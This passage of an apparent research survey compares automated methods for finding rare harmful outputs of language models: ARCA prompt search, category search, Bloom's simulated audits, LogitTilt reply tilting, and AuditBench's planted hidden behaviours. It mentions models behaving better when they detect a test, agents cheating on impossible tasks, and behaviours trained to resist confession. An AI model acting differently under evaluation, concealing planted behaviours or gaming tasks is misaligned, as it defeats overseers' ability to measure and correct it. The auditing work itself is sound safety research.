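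Ordinary failures are easier to find because they seldom depend on one exact string. Rahn and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini for lists of prison survival items in several different wordings. One reply included an improvised blade and a homemade lockpick, another included illicit alcohol, and a third recommended mental resilience and trustworthy relationships. When many similar prompts fail at least some of the time, a search that finds one can find others by trying variations of it. So although one-way functions rule out any guarantee against a skilled attacker, they give little reason to expect a search to miss accidental faults.

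### Would anyone send the prompt?

Early searches often returned prompts that nobody would type. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced ARCA, which changes a prompt x and an output o together, one token at a time. It tries to maximize

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o|x)

where φ scores how well the pair fits a description and λ sets how much it matters that the prompt really produces the output. For example, φ can reward a French prompt with an English continuation. Like GCG, ARCA uses the model's gradients to shortlist new tokens.

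ARCA can change the output as well as the prompt, which is useful when the developer can describe a behavior but doesn't have an example of it. It can also keep the output fixed and search only for a prompt that produces it. In tests of this second use, Jones and colleagues did not allow the prompt and the output to share any tokens. This ruled out prompts that ask the model to repeat the output, a strategy that later dominated the prompts produced by the investigators Li and colleagues trained.

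ARCA found hundreds of prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic statements about celebrities, and some also worked on the larger GPT-3. But one of its French prompts was "faire affluent lieu versdu", which isn't a sentence. Such a prompt shows that a behavior is possible, but it is very little evidence of what users will see.

A trained inverse does better on this point if it learns from real conversations, though it can lose the advantage when further training rewards only success. Even a natural-sounding prompt may be so specific that nobody ever sends it. Rahn and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for categories of prompts, each defined by a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One model proposes categories and another writes queries that fit them, both trained on public collections of real queries. The program runs the queries on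 the target model and scores each category by how badly the replies break a principle. It filters out queries that ask for the bad behavior outright.

Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of searching. One uses reinforcement learning to make the first model propose worse-scoring categories. The other keeps a pool of the queries that led to the worst replies, asks a strong language model what those queries have in common, and tests that description on new queries. Across seven models and the 12 principles, both found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries to the target. They report that the second method usually found them faster, especially with only a few queries.

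A category also makes it easier to estimate how much a failure matters. If c is a category and S is the set of unwanted replies, then c alone contributes

p(c) × p(S|c)

to the total rate of the behavior. If one query in 100,000 falls into the category and 30% of those lead to a failure, a billion queries would produce about 3,000 failures. A developer could estimate p(c) from the records of an earlier model, which would be hopeless for a single prompt that appears only once.

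However, the search itself doesn't use p(c). It looks for the categories with the worst average score, so it repeats the problem of the argmax on a larger scale. In the worked example from the beginning, it would still pick the odd prompts (C) over the ordinary ones (A). Its categories can also become narrow. One covered only queries in Chinese that mentioned advanced technologies, asked for a timeline and looked hundreds or thousands of years ahead. Llama-3.1 8B answered such queries with predictions that AI would rule humanity. This is a real fault, but few users will run into it.

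### Behavior in tests and behavior in use

The target model gives the same probabilities for the same text whether or not anyone is testing it. But if the text used in a test differs from what users send, the model may detect the difference and behave better than usual.

Auditors that invent whole conversations face this problem. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that is given a behavior and writes an explanation of it. The program then invents scenarios that might bring the behavior out, plays the user in each, and has a judge score the transcripts from 1 to 10. It reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

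To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten unusual behaviors. Bloom distinguished the altered models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. The best judge's scores also had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings of 40 transcripts. These results are good evidence that Bloom can measure frequent behaviors, but weak evidence about rare ones, because a model instructed to behave oddly will do so often.

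The results also depend on which model plays the user. For a model that was supposed to become more and more enthusiastic, one auditor found a difference of about six points from the ordinary model, while GPT-5 as auditor found a difference of one point. Bloom's rate therefore describes the scenarios that a particular auditor wrote and acted out, and can't be read as the rate among users.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri different resources, including a codebase, for auditing coding agents. It measured whether the agents followed harmful instructions, cheated on impossible tasks or supported bad changes under pressure. It found that the behavior an auditor elicits can depend on the context the auditor has been given.

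An inverse trained on real conversations produces prompts that resemble what people write and are less likely than these simulations to look like a test. This advantage is mostly limited to short messages. A coding agent may read thousands of lines of files and program output before it misbehaves, but the inverse models in earlier sections usually recover prompts of well under a few hundred tokens. None of them has been shown to produce a convincing working environment, so developers who want to test agents still have to simulate one or use records of real work.

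### Searching for the reply instead

When a bad reply is a rare response to an ordinary prompt, the developer can keep the prompt and make the reply easier to sample. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026), from the Manchester group that developed SODA, compares this approach with searching for prompts. Its program replaces the third stage of Bloom, in which the auditor talks to the target.

Their main method, LogitTilt, runs the target twice for every token. The first run uses the real conversation x. The second adds a system prompt s that tells the model to show the behavior, along with a few opening words π. LogitTilt then draws the next token with probability proportional to

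p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × p(yₜ | s, x, π, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)^β

where β sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose the normal target gives a token a probability of 1%, the instructed one gives it 80%, and only one other token is possible. With β at 1, the token's probability rises to about 4%, and with β at 3 it rises to about 39%. LogitTilt also removes any token that the normal target considers too unlikely.

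The next table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on one behavior, encouraging self-harm. The score is the judge's average rating, over 100 scenarios, of how strongly the transcripts show the behavior. It is given as a percentage, but it isn't the share of transcripts that show the behavior. All the methods except the single sample used about the same computing time.

| Method | What it changes | Score |
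|---|---|---|
| One sample per scenario | Nothing | 23.5 |
| Best of eight samples | Nothing | 51.0 |
| BEAST-in | Adds a string to the user's message | 31.7 |
| FLRT | Adds, inserts and deletes tokens in the message | 33.5 |
| G-PAIR | Revises the auditor's strategy after each round | 66.2 |
| BEAST-out | Searches over the reply | 51.3 |
| TokenBias | Favors words related to the behavior | 64.7 |
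| LogitTilt | Tilts the reply, as above | 99.5 |
| WILT | Combines G-PAIR and LogitTilt | 100.0 |

The two token-by-token searches over the user's message did worse than taking eight samples and keeping the best. WILT, the combined method, beat plain Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviors.

This comparison favors the output methods in one respect, because G-PAIR's transcripts come from the normal target, while LogitTilt's come from a target whose probabilities it has changed. A score of 99.5 shows that suitable replies exist but not that users will see them. Skapars and Manino addressed this by checking that the normal target gave the tilted replies at least as high an average probability per token as its own replies. This is only partly reassuring, because the tilt also favors tokens that were already likely, which can raise the average even when a few decisive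 words are improbable.

A second check is more convincing. It measured how many ordinary replies were needed for the best of them to score as high as one tilted reply. Across six combinations of model and behavior, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5, so the normal target could reach the same scores without any tilt. However, the ordinary replies differed from the tilted ones, so the tilted replies may not be representative. PosteriorBench measures this problem.

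LogitTilt has an advantage over steering hidden states because it only reweights tokens that the normal target might have generated anyway, while steering can put a model into states that no prompt produces. But the experiment doesn't show that searching over outputs beats inversion in general. It tested three input methods, two that search for added strings and one that rewrites the auditor's strategy, but no trained inverse. All four targets were also small, with about 3 to 4.5 billion parameters.

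Each of the two approaches can produce the input the other needs. LogitTilt needs a conversation in which the behavior could plausibly occur, and an inverse needs an unwanted reply that the target might really give.

### What finding nothing shows

In 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* acknowledged that using one model to look for another's faults "does not promise to find all critical oversights". Ordinary sampling at least puts an upper limit on how often a behavior occurs. If n prompts that represent real use never produce it, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 100,000 harmless replies, the rate of harmful ones is probably below 3 in 100,000, so a billion replies could still include up to 30,000 failures.

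A failed search gives no such limit, because how much it lowers the chance of a fault depends on how often the search misses a behavior that is there. The AuditBench agent with the best prompt-generating tool found the planted behavior in 58% of runs. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden fault. If the developer's search is equally good and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance to 15%. If the search succeeds only 22% of the time, the average rate on AuditBench's hardest group, finding nothing lowers it only to 25%.

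Repeating the same search may add little, because it can fail for the same reason every time. One of the 14 behaviors in AuditBench was skepticism toward AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent on a model that had been trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. The agent identified the behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the improved raw-text tool. After a failed chat run, they would therefore have learned far more from one run with the raw-text tool than from another with chat.

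A weak search can also rank models wrongly. Under plain Bloom, Qwen3.5-4B looked safer than Llama-3.2-3B by more than 30 points on encouraging self-harm, giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions. Skapars and Manino found the two equally unsafe under WILT. A developer who relied on Bloom's results would have thought Qwen was safer, when its unsafe behavior was only harder to find.

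The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Access to the target | Main cost | Realism of prompts | What finding nothing shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Replies | Many runs for rare behaviors | As good as the sample of users | The rate is probably below 3/n |
| Trained inverse | Replies, and probabilities for preference training | Training, often for each target | Good if trained on real prompts, but can drift toward repetition | No limit on the rate |
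| ARCA | Weights | A new search for each behavior | Poor | Very little, since the search may have got stuck |
| Category search | Replies | Training the generators and scoring models | Good, though categories can be narrow | No category it tried scored badly |
| Bloom | Replies | Auditor and judge for every scenario | Plausible but invented | One auditor's scenarios didn't bring the behavior out |
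| BLOOM-WILT | Next-token probabilities | Several rounds per scenario, no training | Same as Bloom | More than Bloom, unless the target also refuses the instructed version |

In the last exception, no method raised the score of Google's Gemma-4-E4B on encouraging self-harm above 50%. Skapars and Manino suggest that the model sometimes refuses even when the system prompt tells it to show the behavior, which gives LogitTilt little signal to use. This matters in practice because the low score may mean that the model is safer, or that this method is worse at testing it.

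A developer can reduce this uncertainty by planting known behaviors in copies of the model and counting how many the search finds. AuditBench provides the method, but also shows that the result depends heavily on how the behaviors are planted. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model on one narrow behavior may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually during training. A search that finds most planted behaviors could therefore still miss many faults the developer didn't plant.
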